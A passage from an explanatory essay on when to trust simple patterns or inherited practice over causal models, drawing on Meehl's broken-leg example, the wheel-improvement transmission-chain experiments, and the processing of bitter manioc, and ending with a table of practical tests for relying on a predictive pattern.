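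Simple rules also miss rare facts that obviously matter. The psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that correctly predicts, most weeks, that a certain professor will go to the cinema. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. It has no term for broken legs because they were too rare in the data, but we understand how a broken leg makes it hard to get to the cinema. Meehl thought people should override formulas only in cases as clear as this, because they tend to find exceptions too readily.

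### Improving a wheel without understanding it

All these patterns came from people who knew what they were looking for. In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019), Maxime Derex and colleagues asked whether a technology can improve when the people working on it don't understand it. In their experiment, which Wentworth describes, people tried to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping track by moving the weight on each of its four spokes.

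Two things affect the wheel's speed. Weights close to the hub make it easier to set spinning, and an uneven arrangement can give it a push at the start. Participants worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts, then passed the last two settings and their speeds to the next person. Afterwards, participants looked at pairs of wheels and predicted which would be faster.

The wheels got faster along the chains, but people at the end predicted no better than people at the start. Each person could keep what worked, make a small change and pass on the better version. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* likewise concludes from this line of work that selectively copying successful solutions is enough to improve them over generations.

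In a second set of chains, people also passed on a written theory of how the wheel worked. Their wheels were no faster, and their overall understanding was no better. Most theories covered only one of the two effects. People who inherited a theory about keeping weights near the hub tended to vary the weights' distance from the hub in their tests, so they learned less about balance. These partial theories narrowed what people tried, much as the account of extra heartbeats had narrowed what doctors looked for before CAST.

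The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives an example from outside the laboratory, with higher stakes. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains compounds that release cyanide. Amazonian peoples who have long eaten it scrape, grate, wash and boil it over several days, and can't explain why every step is necessary. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so someone who reasoned from those effects would drop the other steps. The slow poisoning might take years to appear, and they would have trouble connecting it with the change.

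Here, relying on tradition was safer than relying on a plausible mechanism. The case shows that many generations of selection can preserve knowledge that no single person has, even when each person gets poor feedback. But traders who took manioc to Africa didn't always take the procedure with it, and some communities there still suffer from chronic cyanide poisoning.

Researchers dispute how far the wheel experiment supports the general claim. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* reports that a second study with the same set-up found that understanding did help people improve the wheel. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* describes a continuing disagreement over whether complex technology needs causal reasoning. The original experiment shows that people can improve the wheel without understanding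 how it works, but understanding may still help them improve it faster.

The task suited trial and error because the track was fixed, every attempt gave an exact time within moments, and nobody could gain by faking a fast wheel. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* notes that when a tradition's original materials run out, someone who has only copied the technique may be unable to adapt it.

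On a longer track, the push at the start would matter less, so the best arrangement of the wheel's weights might be different. The last person in a chain would have a good setting for the old track but little idea which way to move the weights for the new one. People who start from a good wheel and make small changes also see few bad wheels, so they miss the comparisons that would separate the two effects.

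### Checking the conditions

Quick correction can partly make up for a changing environment, as when forecasters adjust a biased model, but it can't help when a decision changes only an indicator that has no effect on the target. Scarce data are a reason to prefer a crude pattern to a richer model, but they don't make the crude pattern safe if the other conditions for relying on it aren't met.

| Condition | Practical test | If it fails |
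|---|---|---|
| The decision needs only a forecast | Ask whether it would still be worthwhile if it changed neither the sign nor the outcome | Run a small randomised trial that changes the sign and measures the target |
| Conditions resemble those already seen | Withhold the most extreme or unfamiliar cases from training, then test on them | Add such cases to the data, or use a mechanism model alongside the pattern |
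| Errors show quickly and someone corrects them | Find out when the true outcome arrives, and whether past errors predict new ones | Audit the true outcome in a random sample, and update the model on a schedule |
| Nobody gains by faking the sign | List who benefits if the sign changes, and what changing it would cost them | Choose signs that are harder to fake, and audit the true outcome |
| Data are too scarce or noisy for a richer model | Compare the simple rule with the richer one on new cases | Use the richer model if it predicts better |
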